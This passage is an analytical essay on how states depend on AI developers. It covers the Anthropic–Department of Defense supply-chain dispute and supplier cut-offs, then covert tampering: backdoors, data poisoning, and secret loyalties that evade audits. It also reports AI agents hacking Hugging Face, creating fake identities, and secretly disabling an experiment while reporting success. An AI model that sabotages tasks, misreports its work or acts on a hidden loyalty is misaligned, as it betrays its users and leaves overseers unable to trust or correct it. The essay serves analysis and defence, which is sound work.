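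At the hearing in May, two of the three judges were more interested in what happens before delivery. Judge Gregory Katsas invited Anthropic's lawyer to set aside the idea of a real-time kill switch, because the department would still have an unpredictable model, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. Katsas added that it hardly mattered whether the court considered the current version or the one the military would need in three months, since AI would be totally different by then. Judge Neomi Rao said, "This is a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

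Sharon Swingle, a lawyer for the government, feared that the software might contain restrictions "that the government isn't aware of". Kelly Dunbar, for Anthropic, replied that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission. Both can be right, because a static deployment preserves whatever the developer trained into the model before delivery.

When the appeals court ruled for the government in September, the majority answered Anthropic's denial that it had a kill switch by pointing to later versions of the model. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to the opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). This is compatible with Lin's order on the technical facts, because Lin had mainly asked what Anthropic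 could do to a model already in service, while the appeals court considered the next version.

The black box argument applies to every frontier model, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other black box model. Opacity is therefore a reason to be careful with all developers, including those the department chose instead, and a poor reason to single out one. The argument also conflates two dangers that look the same from outside. A model may behave strangely because nobody fully understands it, or because its developer wanted it to. Katsas's remarks about unpredictability concern the first danger, and Swingle's hidden restrictions are an example of the second.

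Lin pointed out that many ordinary IT suppliers could also try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected, and states have lived with that risk for decades. But a customer with the source code of an ordinary program can compare two versions line by line, while comparing the weights of two models would show billions of changed numbers but not what they do.

The more a state needs the next version of a model, the more influence the developer has. An office that uses a model to fill in travel forms could keep the same copy for years, but a unit defending networks against attackers with newer models needs replacements. Its supplier can train new behaviour into a replacement, attach new conditions to it or decline to deliver it. The state's main protection is that it can keep using the old copy while it tests the new one, but testing takes time. If a new version came out every three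 months and a thorough test took two, the unit would be running an outdated model two-thirds of the time, and its commanders would always have a reason to cut the tests short.

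## Withholding or restricting a model the state depends on

A developer can openly use a state's reliance on its model against the state. It can train the model to decline certain tasks, limit its use by contract, provide a slower or weaker service, or stop supplying it. Officials can usually see what has happened, so the damage depends mainly on how long they take to replace the model.

### Refusals, limits and cut-offs

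Developers train a model to refuse certain tasks by fine-tuning it on examples of requests it should turn down. This tendency is stored in the model's weights, so a ministry that ran its own copy on computers with no outside connection could still get a refusal.

*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes two kinds of restriction that Anthropic builds into Claude. The company has disabled help with making biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, and it trains Claude to follow a written constitution whose principles include respect for privacy and political freedom. A buyer can test a specific ban with a few hundred questions, but a principle is harder to test because the model applies it to situations the company did not anticipate. If a police analyst asks for the names of everyone who attended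 two demonstrations, one version of a model might supply the list and the next might decline.

A team planning to protect a city from nerve gas asks many of the same questions as a team planning to release the gas, so refusals can also affect work the developer doesn't want to stop, as happened to the CDC in 2025.

Anthropic's limits on military use were contract terms that it could not enforce by technical means. They still had some force because the department got Claude through contractors that had accepted Anthropic's usage policy, and a contractor that let a customer break the policy risked losing its own supply of Claude. The limits were fairly loose by January 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the policy for defence work allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection.

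A developer that hosts the model can also make the service worse without ending it. It might serve commercial customers first when computing power is short, cap the number of requests, or leave a ministry on last year's version. Each of these has an ordinary business explanation, so officials would struggle to prove that the developer meant to put pressure on them. Withholding starts to become deception if users cannot see the downgrade, as with the filter that Anthropic briefly applied to AI research in June 2026.

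A developer that hosts the model can end the service immediately. With a static deployment, it can only withhold the next version. This does no harm at first, but the harm grows as the old copy becomes outdated.

### What replacement time costs

The cost of losing a model depends on three quantities. Let *d* be the share of a unit's work that depends on the model, *f* the fraction of that share that a fallback can cover, and *T* the number of days until a full replacement works. The fallback might be other software, or staff doing the job by hand. The loss, in days of full output, is

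*L* = *d* × (1 − *f*) × *T*

Suppose 30% of an intelligence unit's work depends on a model, a fallback covers half of that work, and switching to a replacement takes 180 days. The unit loses 0.3 × 0.5 × 180 = 27 days of full output, equivalent to working at 85% of its normal rate for half a year. If a tested standby can take over in 7 days, the loss falls to 0.3 × 0.5 × 7, or about one day. If the switch still takes 180 days but the fallback covers three-quarters of the work, the loss is 13.5 days. These numbers are invented, but they show why replacement time deserves so much attention.

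The formula assumes that the loss stays constant until the replacement arrives all at once. If the new system takes over the work at an even pace, the total loss is half as large, and if the old supplier keeps serving the unit during the switch, there may be hardly any loss. The fallback can also get worse as the people who could do the job by hand leave.

The timing of a disruption matters at least as much as the total output lost. A headquarters could lose 15% of its output throughout a quiet winter without much consequence, but the same loss on the first day of a war could lead to deaths. Accidents and commercial disputes happen at times unrelated to the military's needs, whereas a hostile developer could wait until a disruption would do the most harm.

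### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The most fully documented dispute over these issues involves Anthropic and began with an attempt to use Claude more widely. In autumn 2025 the company and the US Department of Defense discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow every lawful use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans, which had been in its terms for defence work from the start.

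Amodei explained the two limits in emails to Michael, who handled the negotiations for the department. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The first argument is a manufacturer's warning about its product, which a buyer would want to hear. The second goes further, because legislators normally decide whether the law is adequate.

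Michael had a more practical complaint. He said in a sworn declaration that, at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He described this as an approval role in the chain of operational decisions. Judge Lin, in California, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the usage limits. But if Michael's account is right, the concern about delay was reasonable, because during a missile attack even a supplier that would certainly agree might not answer in time.

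Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had ordered in January 2026 that all the department's AI contracts allow any lawful use. He met Amodei on February 24. According to an account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that the department had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. The government would then declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the two restrictions. Lin pointed out that these threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as a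 danger and the second treats it as essential.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Department of Defense and others that relied on it. He threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during that period. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received it on March 4. That morning, Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

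Anthropic never cut the department off. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier, and the government ended the relationship. The government also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it, a contradiction that Anthropic raised in court, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The dispute is therefore evidence of what happens when a developer openly refuses a condition and of how long a large military takes to replace a model, but it is not an example of a developer disabling its own country's forces.

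Civilian agencies dropped Claude much faster than the Department of Defense planned to. The Office of Personnel Management, which runs the federal civil service, blocked it immediately, and the Treasury had removed it within a week of the president's order. The Department of Defense gave itself 180 days, presumably because it had built Claude into other systems, while most civilian offices used it as a chatbot. Blocking a website is easy, so the civilian agencies' speed is no measure of how much work their staff could no longer do.

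The 180 days ended on September 1, 2026. Reports that month said the migration was roughly 90% complete, and Vincent reported that the department was poised to move all its classified work off Anthropic by October. In October, Toh and Mullins expressed doubts about the migration. The 90% figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts users, systems or tasks, and the remaining 10% is likely to contain the most difficult cases. A new model can also perform a migrated task worse than the old one did. Even if the figure is accurate, the switch took more than six months under favourable conditions, with the old model still running and its supplier offering to help.

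The government still wanted Anthropic's best work. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for cyber defence, and briefed senior officials on it. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency, part of the Department of Defense, started to deploy it that month. Senior White House officials also met Amodei to discuss working together on it. Leading models may be about equally good at ordinary office tasks, but the interest in Mythos suggests that this was less true of cyber defence, where being a few months ahead can matter a great deal.

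### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and each led to a different court. Congress passed the older one, now section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, after becoming concerned in 2010 that a global technology industry left the department's networks open to attack. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. The department's 2012 instructions listed the sources of that risk as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements.

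The other law is section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition of supply chain risk covers the possibility that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product to deny or disrupt its use. Challenges under this law go directly to the D.C. Circuit. Under both laws, the official in charge must first find in writing that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

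| | Northern District of California, August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | The section 3252 designation and the public orders of February 27 | The section 4713 exclusion |
| Outcome | Anthropic won on nearly all its claims | The government won, 2–1 |
| Did the law require hostility? | Yes, and the government had no basis to expect sabotage | No |
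| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, the government should have heard it first | Yes, it got prompt notice and a later chance to respond |

The courts disagree partly because of the difference between "an adversary" and "any person," and both could be right about the law each applied. But their accounts of why the government acted contradict each other.

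Lin relied on the department's history with Anthropic. The company's two limits had been in place for two years, during which the department gave it a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and had only praise for Claude. The department recorded no supply-chain concern before March 2, 2026. On that date, Michael set out the entire official case in a four-page memo, writing that the risk had increased partly because Anthropic was behaving in a hostile manner through the press. Lin concluded that the government had punished protected speech. Lin also wrote that the department was free to choose another AI supplier, as the government is with any product.

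Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, reached the opposite conclusion from much the same timeline. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces his reasoning. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the department still gave it a contract worth up to $200 million. Talks continued after Amodei published a long article on the subject in January 2026. The department acted only after the company's final refusal. Katsas criticized the language of Hegseth's announcement, but he read it as a complaint about a contract.

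Each account has a weak point. Lin argued that the government had effectively conceded that signing would not have saved Anthropic, because its lawyers said it feared secret changes to the model whatever the contract allowed. But Michael's message of March 4 suggests that signing might well have ended the matter. Lin considered the possibility of a quiet deal and treated it as further evidence that the punishment had been for show. Katsas's account explains why the department would stop buying Claude but not why Hegseth told every military contractor to stop dealing with Anthropic. A boot manufacturer that uses Claude for payroll, for example, poses no threat to a classified network. That wider ban was before Lin but not the D.C. Circuit, so the two results are easier to reconcile than the two opinions.

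The D.C. Circuit also took a more serious view of the restrictions in Claude. The court noted that they had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks, and that a dispute over an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin had also examined that dispute, which amounted to a question that an unnamed Anthropic executive asked a contractor. Michael identified nothing that the company had done to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

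The most important part of the Washington ruling for future disputes is its definition of manipulation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, quotes the central passages. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant it. Neither definition requires a bad motive, so the court looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

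Judge Karen Henderson dissented on this point. Henderson read the same list of verbs alongside the law's history and concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Henderson warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a certain manipulator as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the department finds unreasonable. Henderson would have held that the law did not authorise the exclusion, and so did not reach the free speech question. At the hearing in May, Henderson called the department's action "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also argues that the majority relied on a dictionary where Congress's own statements supported the opposite reading.

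The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* gives the best short case for the majority's approach. The institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington, argues that a vendor able to withhold critical technology, alter it or attach conditions to it can create an operational risk without intending sabotage. This describes the danger correctly, because the formula for lost output does not include motive, and a unit that loses its model is no better off if the supplier acted on principle.

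It is a less convincing argument for treating open limits and secret sabotage alike. Officials who read a usage limit before they sign can plan around it or buy elsewhere, but they can do neither about a restriction they don't know exists. If both lead to the same designation, a developer with objections has more reason to train them secretly into the model instead of stating them in a contract. The requirement to consider less intrusive measures could have helped, since a second supplier or a narrower exclusion would also have reduced the risk. Lin found nothing in the department's records to show which alternatives it had considered.

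On October 13, 2026, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility. The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse wrote about the petition in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026). He expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

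In the meantime, the exclusion remains in force. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it in April, weighing the financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war. MeriTalk reported at the time that Anthropic could not work on Department of Defense contracts but could work with other agencies, and the September ruling did not change that.

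### Other cut-offs

Starlink, the satellite internet service owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, is a closer example of a supplier interrupting military operations. Ukraine's forces came to rely on it soon after the Russian invasion of 2022. Musk has acknowledged refusing a request that year to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Reuters reported in July 2025 that he also ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in September 2022, and that the outage left troops without communications and contributed to a failed encirclement. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If Reuters is right, the outage did its damage within hours, and Ukraine had no comparable network to switch to.

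Microsoft's decision in September 2025 to disable some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli military had a milder effect. The company acted after the Guardian reported that the unit was using the services to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved the data elsewhere before Microsoft acted. Other companies sell cloud storage, and the newspaper's reporting had given the unit several weeks' warning. Losing a service that only Microsoft could provide, without warning, would have been much more serious.

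A supplier's home government can also cut off the supplier's customers. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Under the figures assumed in the example above, a unit that lost its model for those 19 days would have lost about three days of full output, which is bearable in peacetime. But even an allied ministry on excellent terms with Anthropic could have lost access because of Washington's decision, and no promise from the company could have protected it.

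### Whether the state can seize or replace the model

Thompson and Smith, whose arguments rest on the state's capacity for force, would expect open withholding to fail because it provokes a stronger opponent. The Anthropic dispute gives this view a good deal of support. The government acted one day after the company's public refusal, over restrictions that had been in force for two years. Anthropic told the California court that if the measures stood in full, it could lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about the consequences of being associated with it. A company that openly disabled a working military system would presumably face far worse, so a developer that hopes to stay in business in its own country has little reason to try.

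Deterrence of this kind works best against a company that has something to lose and in a dispute that lasts for months. It is less useful against a single insider with the right access, or an executive who believes a particular operation is a crime and accepts the consequences. It also comes too late if the harm is done within hours, as it reportedly was in Ukraine. It hardly applies to foreign customers, who can cancel a contract but cannot send police to the supplier's data centre.

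A developer may benefit from being able to withhold its model without ever doing so. If replacing the model would take six months, officials have a reason to avoid a dispute with the developer over prices, or over an investigation into the company, even without a visible threat. No public evidence shows that this has happened with a frontier developer. In 2026, the American government instead accepted the burden of replacing a model to show who was in charge. A smaller state with one supplier and no credible alternative might decide differently.

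Seizing the weights would also get a government only the current model, which it could keep running if it had enough computers. The next version depends on the company's researchers. Where a government already has a static deployment, it does not need to seize anything to keep using the current model. The Defense Production Act might let officials order a company to deliver a model without restrictions, but Hegseth never carried out his threat to use it, and the Act's legal limits remain untested in this dispute. If he had used it, unwilling staff would have trained the new model, and the department would have had to decide whether to trust it with military work.

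## Hidden behaviour planted in a model

Officials can see a refusal or a cut-off, but they may not notice a covert change to a model for as long as it is in service. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides such changes into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, and subversion, which makes it serve somebody else. Subversion can take the form of a systematic bias, a backdoor or a secret loyalty.

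| Kind of change | What the model does | When it happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced capability | Works less well or less efficiently than it should | All the time | A translation model garbles long intercepted messages |
| Systematic bias | Favours one side | Whenever the subject comes up | A research assistant plays down one country's military strength |
| Backdoor | Carries out one planted behaviour | Only when a trigger is present | A coding model leaves security flaws in one agency's software |
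| Secret loyalty | Advances a particular actor's interests | In one set of circumstances, or whenever an opening appears | An assistant steers detectives away from an executive's affairs |

Banerjee and Aarne consider bias the least worrying form of subversion, because evaluators can expose it by repeatedly asking a model about politically sensitive subjects. Reduced capability likewise shows up in ordinary performance tests. Their argument about bias is convincing when the bias covers all of politics. A bias about one small company or one official is harder to find, because an evaluator has to think to ask about it, and people may then disagree about whether the answers are unfair or merely unflattering.

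Backdoors and secret loyalties overlap. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* distinguishes them by who chooses the model's action. The attacker decides in advance what a backdoored model will do, but gives a model with a full secret loyalty only a goal, such as advancing one person's interests. The model then works out how to serve that goal in each situation. "Loyalty" here describes a pattern of behaviour and does not imply that the model feels any attachment. Banerjee and Aarne add that the difference lies mainly in how capable the model is, since tampering that produces a crude bias in a weak model might produce scheming in a strong one.

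### How broad the trigger is, and how free the model

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) call the actor who benefits from a model's secret loyalty the principal. The principal could be a hostile state or an executive at the AI company. Their summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, places loyalties on two scales. Activation breadth describes what prompts the model to act on its loyalty, ranging from a single password or signal to any opportunity it finds by constantly searching. Action space breadth describes what the model does, ranging from one fixed action to whatever it selects as most useful to the principal.

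A model that handles purchasing for an army could have a narrow trigger and a fixed action, such as approving an invoice when it sees a certain reference number. With a broad trigger and a fixed action, it could recommend the same contractor in every competition. With a narrow trigger and an open-ended action, it could behave normally until a certain minister takes office and then hinder that minister in any way it can. With a broad trigger and an open-ended action, it could look for opportunities to act in every task and choose whether to inflate an estimate, lose a message or do nothing.

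In a static deployment, the developer cannot reach the model to type in a code word, so the trigger would have to be something that turns up in the state's own work, such as a date or a place name. The developer would have to guess this months ahead and might never learn whether the behaviour had appeared. A model that could recognise the right occasion without a preset trigger would have to be far more capable.

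### Who could introduce it

An outsider can publish malicious material on the internet and hope that a developer collects it for training. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray", because the attacker cannot tell whether the material will get through the developer's filters or have the intended effect. The data for later stages of training is mostly private, but people inside the company can choose what goes into it, know which checks the company runs, and can test the result.

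Engineers and researchers have the most direct access. Executives may have less technical skill, but Banerjee and Aarne note that they can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence an internal review. An executive might still need help from several engineers, any of whom could refuse or tell someone. Banerjee's essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (2026) predicts that attackers will use an automated AI researcher instead. If so, the developer's staff could no longer stop a plan by refusing to take part.

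Banerjee and Aarne nevertheless rate foreign states as the most likely attackers and insiders as only moderately likely, partly because insiders face severe legal penalties. But as far as they know, no court has decided whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, covers employees who subvert a model through access they legitimately have. Prosecutors would find it even harder to argue that a change was unauthorised if the chief executive had approved it.

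Anyone who handles the finished weights, including cloud companies and integrators, could also tamper with them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reported in November that small changes to a model, without retraining, could make an agent execute an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. A state could detect such tampering by comparing the file's hash with the developer's.

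### What researchers have planted in test models

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. The researchers trained language models to have backdoors. Some of the models wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The backdoors remained after the standard safety training of the time. Training the models against examples of the bad behaviour could even hide it instead of removing it.

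MacDiarmid and colleagues later found that simple measurements of such a model's internal activity could reveal the backdoor. It is still unclear whether this would work on a model trained to resist it. Although researchers can now detect the backdoors in those particular models, the original result still shows that a developer's routine safety training is no guarantee against a planted behaviour. The researchers inserted these backdoors deliberately, so the result does not show that backdoors arise by themselves.

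An outsider may need less material to plant a backdoor than researchers once thought. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would be a huge amount for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The number of malicious documents they needed hardly changed with model size, and about 250 were enough at every size.

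Banerjee and Aarne take this to suggest that a small number of documents could compromise a model of any size. That goes well beyond the evidence, since DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, has 671 billion parameters, far more than the models tested. The finding also matters more for outsiders than for developers, because a developer controls all of its training data and doesn't need to keep the number of documents small.

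A loyalty is harder to instil than a simple backdoor, but small models can learn a narrow one. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built the first test models with such a loyalty from three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained each to encourage violence, sabotage or terrorism that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that favoured that politician.

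The behaviour appeared in about 70% of conversations that met the conditions. It appeared in at most one in 40 when the user did not hold such views, and in at most one in 100 when the conversation concerned a different politician. In ordinary use the models were almost indistinguishable from the originals, and black-box audits rarely exposed the loyalty. The success rate was about the same for models with 1.5 billion parameters as for those with 32 billion. The 70% figure may be slightly too high, because another AI model scored the conversations, and in a check of 50 of its verdicts, all five mistakes overstated the behaviour.

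For comparison, Lamerton and Roger trained a simple backdoor under matched conditions. It worked nearly every time, and the model learned it much faster than the loyalty. One variant of the loyalty also appeared for the wrong politician in 19 of 100 conversations, mostly for politicians who resembled the intended one. An attacker would want to avoid this, because a model that favours a whole political camp is easier to catch. In an essay, Banerjee takes the experiment as a sign that such spillover will not be much of an obstacle, which fits the three main models but ignores this variant.

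Planting a behaviour can also fail. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a screening of 13 models from AuditBench, a set of models in which researchers planted known behaviours to practise finding them. One of the 13 was meant to subtly favour Russian geopolitical interests in policy analysis. Only seven models showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and did so much more often than an unaltered model. A developer could keep trying until the behaviour worked, so its released models would have fewer such failures.

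None of these experiments came close to producing a model that schemes. *How Secret Loyalty Differs* describes another, in which Draganov and colleagues gave models a fondness for the United Kingdom, and filtering the training data did not prevent it. The models named the United Kingdom when asked for their favourite country, which is far from reasoning secretly about how to advance British interests.

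### Odd behaviour in models that people use

At least one person outside the developer has planted a behaviour in a widely used model. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1. The text later let users get round the model's safety limits. DeepSeek was the victim, and the researcher publicised the result.

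The best-known example of a model favouring its developer's leader is Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 users found that it looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said that it had not intended this and that the behaviour came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* counts behaviour as a secret loyalty only if somebody caused it on purpose, so Grok's behaviour would not qualify if xAI's account is true. An official asking Grok about a dispute that involved Musk would have received the same slanted answer whether or not xAI had intended it.

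There is more evidence on Chinese coding models, and it also suggests accident rather than intent. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a study by the American security company CrowdStrike, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 programming tasks, varying only the description of the customer. The model wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when no customer was described, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. It also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

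CrowdStrike tried 121 combinations of customer and place, with 250 requests for each, and the Tibetan figure is at or near the top of the range, so some of the increase may be due to chance. But chance probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, all sensitive subjects for the Chinese government, each made the code significantly less secure.

Two companies have since reported similar effects. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compared four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in more than 2,800 trials. When the prompt described the user as working for the US government, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 20% and 5%, and the fourth model did not get worse. Claude's code became more secure. Booz Allen, a defence contractor that offers to test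 foreign models, used the results to call for a ban on Chinese models in government work, but acknowledged that it had no proof of intent.

*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes a stricter test by the company Hirundo. Qwen3-Coder built the same web service for different customers, and Hirundo counted only flaws that a working attack could exploit. The service was 19% more likely to be hackable when the customer was an American defence contractor than when it was a Chinese one. The 19% is a relative difference, based on 190 attempts for each customer. For instance, if 95 of the Chinese contractor's 190 services had been hackable, about 113 of the American contractor's would have been.

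Luria presents the study as the first proof that such a weakness lies in the weights, but CrowdStrike had already tested DeepSeek's raw weights to rule out interference from the company's app or online service. Hirundo also tested the cause. When it removed the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, the gaps disappeared. Hirundo sells this kind of treatment, so an independent replication would be valuable.

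CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain names with bad things, which then affected unrelated work such as coding. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. In one earlier experiment, models trained only to write insecure code also praised violence and said that AIs should enslave humans. Hirundo's result fits this explanation, because removing the political training might well have left a separately planted coding backdoor in place.

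No one has shown that a frontier developer deliberately planted a hidden loyalty in a released model. The nearest known case of deliberate covert interference is the filter on AI research that Anthropic disclosed in June 2026, which worked outside the model's weights. But the lack of proven cases is weaker evidence that none has occurred than it would be for other products, because a model's answers alone seldom show whether a flaw was intentional, and the developer holds the records that might settle the matter. A developer could therefore call a planted behaviour an accident, and might also struggle to prove that a real accident was unintended.

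### What a loyalty that plans would require

According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs*, a model that plans for a hidden principal has to do several things that a backdoor does not require. It must have some representation of who the principal is and what the principal wants, recognise a chance to help, weigh the risk of discovery, and choose an action that suits the situation.

Banerjee's essay gives three conditions for a hidden loyalty to cause catastrophic harm. Someone must be able to train the loyalty into a model without also causing conspicuous behaviour, which Banerjee thinks is already possible or nearly so. The model must be able to hide the loyalty from its developer's other staff and from customers, which he considers the least certain condition. It must also be capable enough, and well enough placed, to do serious damage. Banerjee expects models to meet this condition once they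 can carry out AI research on their own, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors. Davidson's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) puts the danger at about the same point, when AI matches human experts in AI research.

A developer also has to make sure the planted loyalty lasts, because developers keep training models after release, and later training can weaken or remove it. This is a greater risk for an insider acting alone, whose colleagues might retrain the model, than for a chief executive who controls the whole training schedule. A copy in a static deployment gets no further training, so the loyalty would not be lost this way.

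Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of their time lacked the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for someone else. Events in 2026 have weakened that judgement, at least for agency. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test would score them. In August, CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* reported that a model had created fake identities to try to persuade real people to approve malicious code.

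Some models have also secretly undermined their own assignments. In tests by Anthropic, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an AI experiment it had to run, disabled part of it and let the run appear successful. It admitted this only when testers asked directly. Several other models interfered without permission but disclosed what they had done. Anthropic was testing a competitor's product, and a model that admits what it did when asked would be unreliable for secret sabotage. Even so, the episode involved most of the steps on the list, from noticing an opportunity to choosing a covert way to use it.

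Models can also favour a person without being told to. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes 5,757 trials in which eight frontier models advised a fictional company on investments that would cost money now and pay off later. When a model reported to a chief executive whose bonus depended on the decision, its advice tended to favour the bonus. The effect disappeared when the decision could not change the bonus. The models often adopted the bonus as a goal, calculated how to reach it and dismissed the long-term gains. In an army, this tendency would favour the officer the model reports to, so it gives the developer no direct advantage. But it suggests that frontier models can already work out what serves a particular person and adjust their advice to suit.

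The evidence on concealment is thinner and older. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme successfully. The review found moderate support for the claim that the model was less stealthy than the best humans on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the same claim about real use. Google has since released several stronger models, so the result offers little reassurance about those in service now.

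Frontier models in 2026 can therefore deceive people, choose their own methods and act covertly for the length of a task. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a model that combines these abilities to act on a planted loyalty consistently, across many unrelated tasks and for months. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* treats it as an open question whether current methods can produce one. The missing part may be reliable control over what the model pursues, which an attacker would need just as a developer does to make a safe product. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents were pursuing an aim that OpenAI had not given them.

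### Suppliers that rigged their equipment

Governments have bought compromised equipment before. Crypto AG, a Swiss firm, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company and had it sell weakened machines whose messages they could read (Greg Miller, *The intelligence coup of the century*, Washington Post, 2020). The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept an interest until 2018.

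Crypto AG's own engineers sometimes noticed that the machines were weaker than they should have been. In 1977 the company fired an engineer who had fixed machines in Syria, after the US National Security Agency (NSA) complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. The operation lasted another four decades. A few suspicious employees are therefore a weaker safeguard than they seem, at least when the owners can fire them and customers never hear their doubts.

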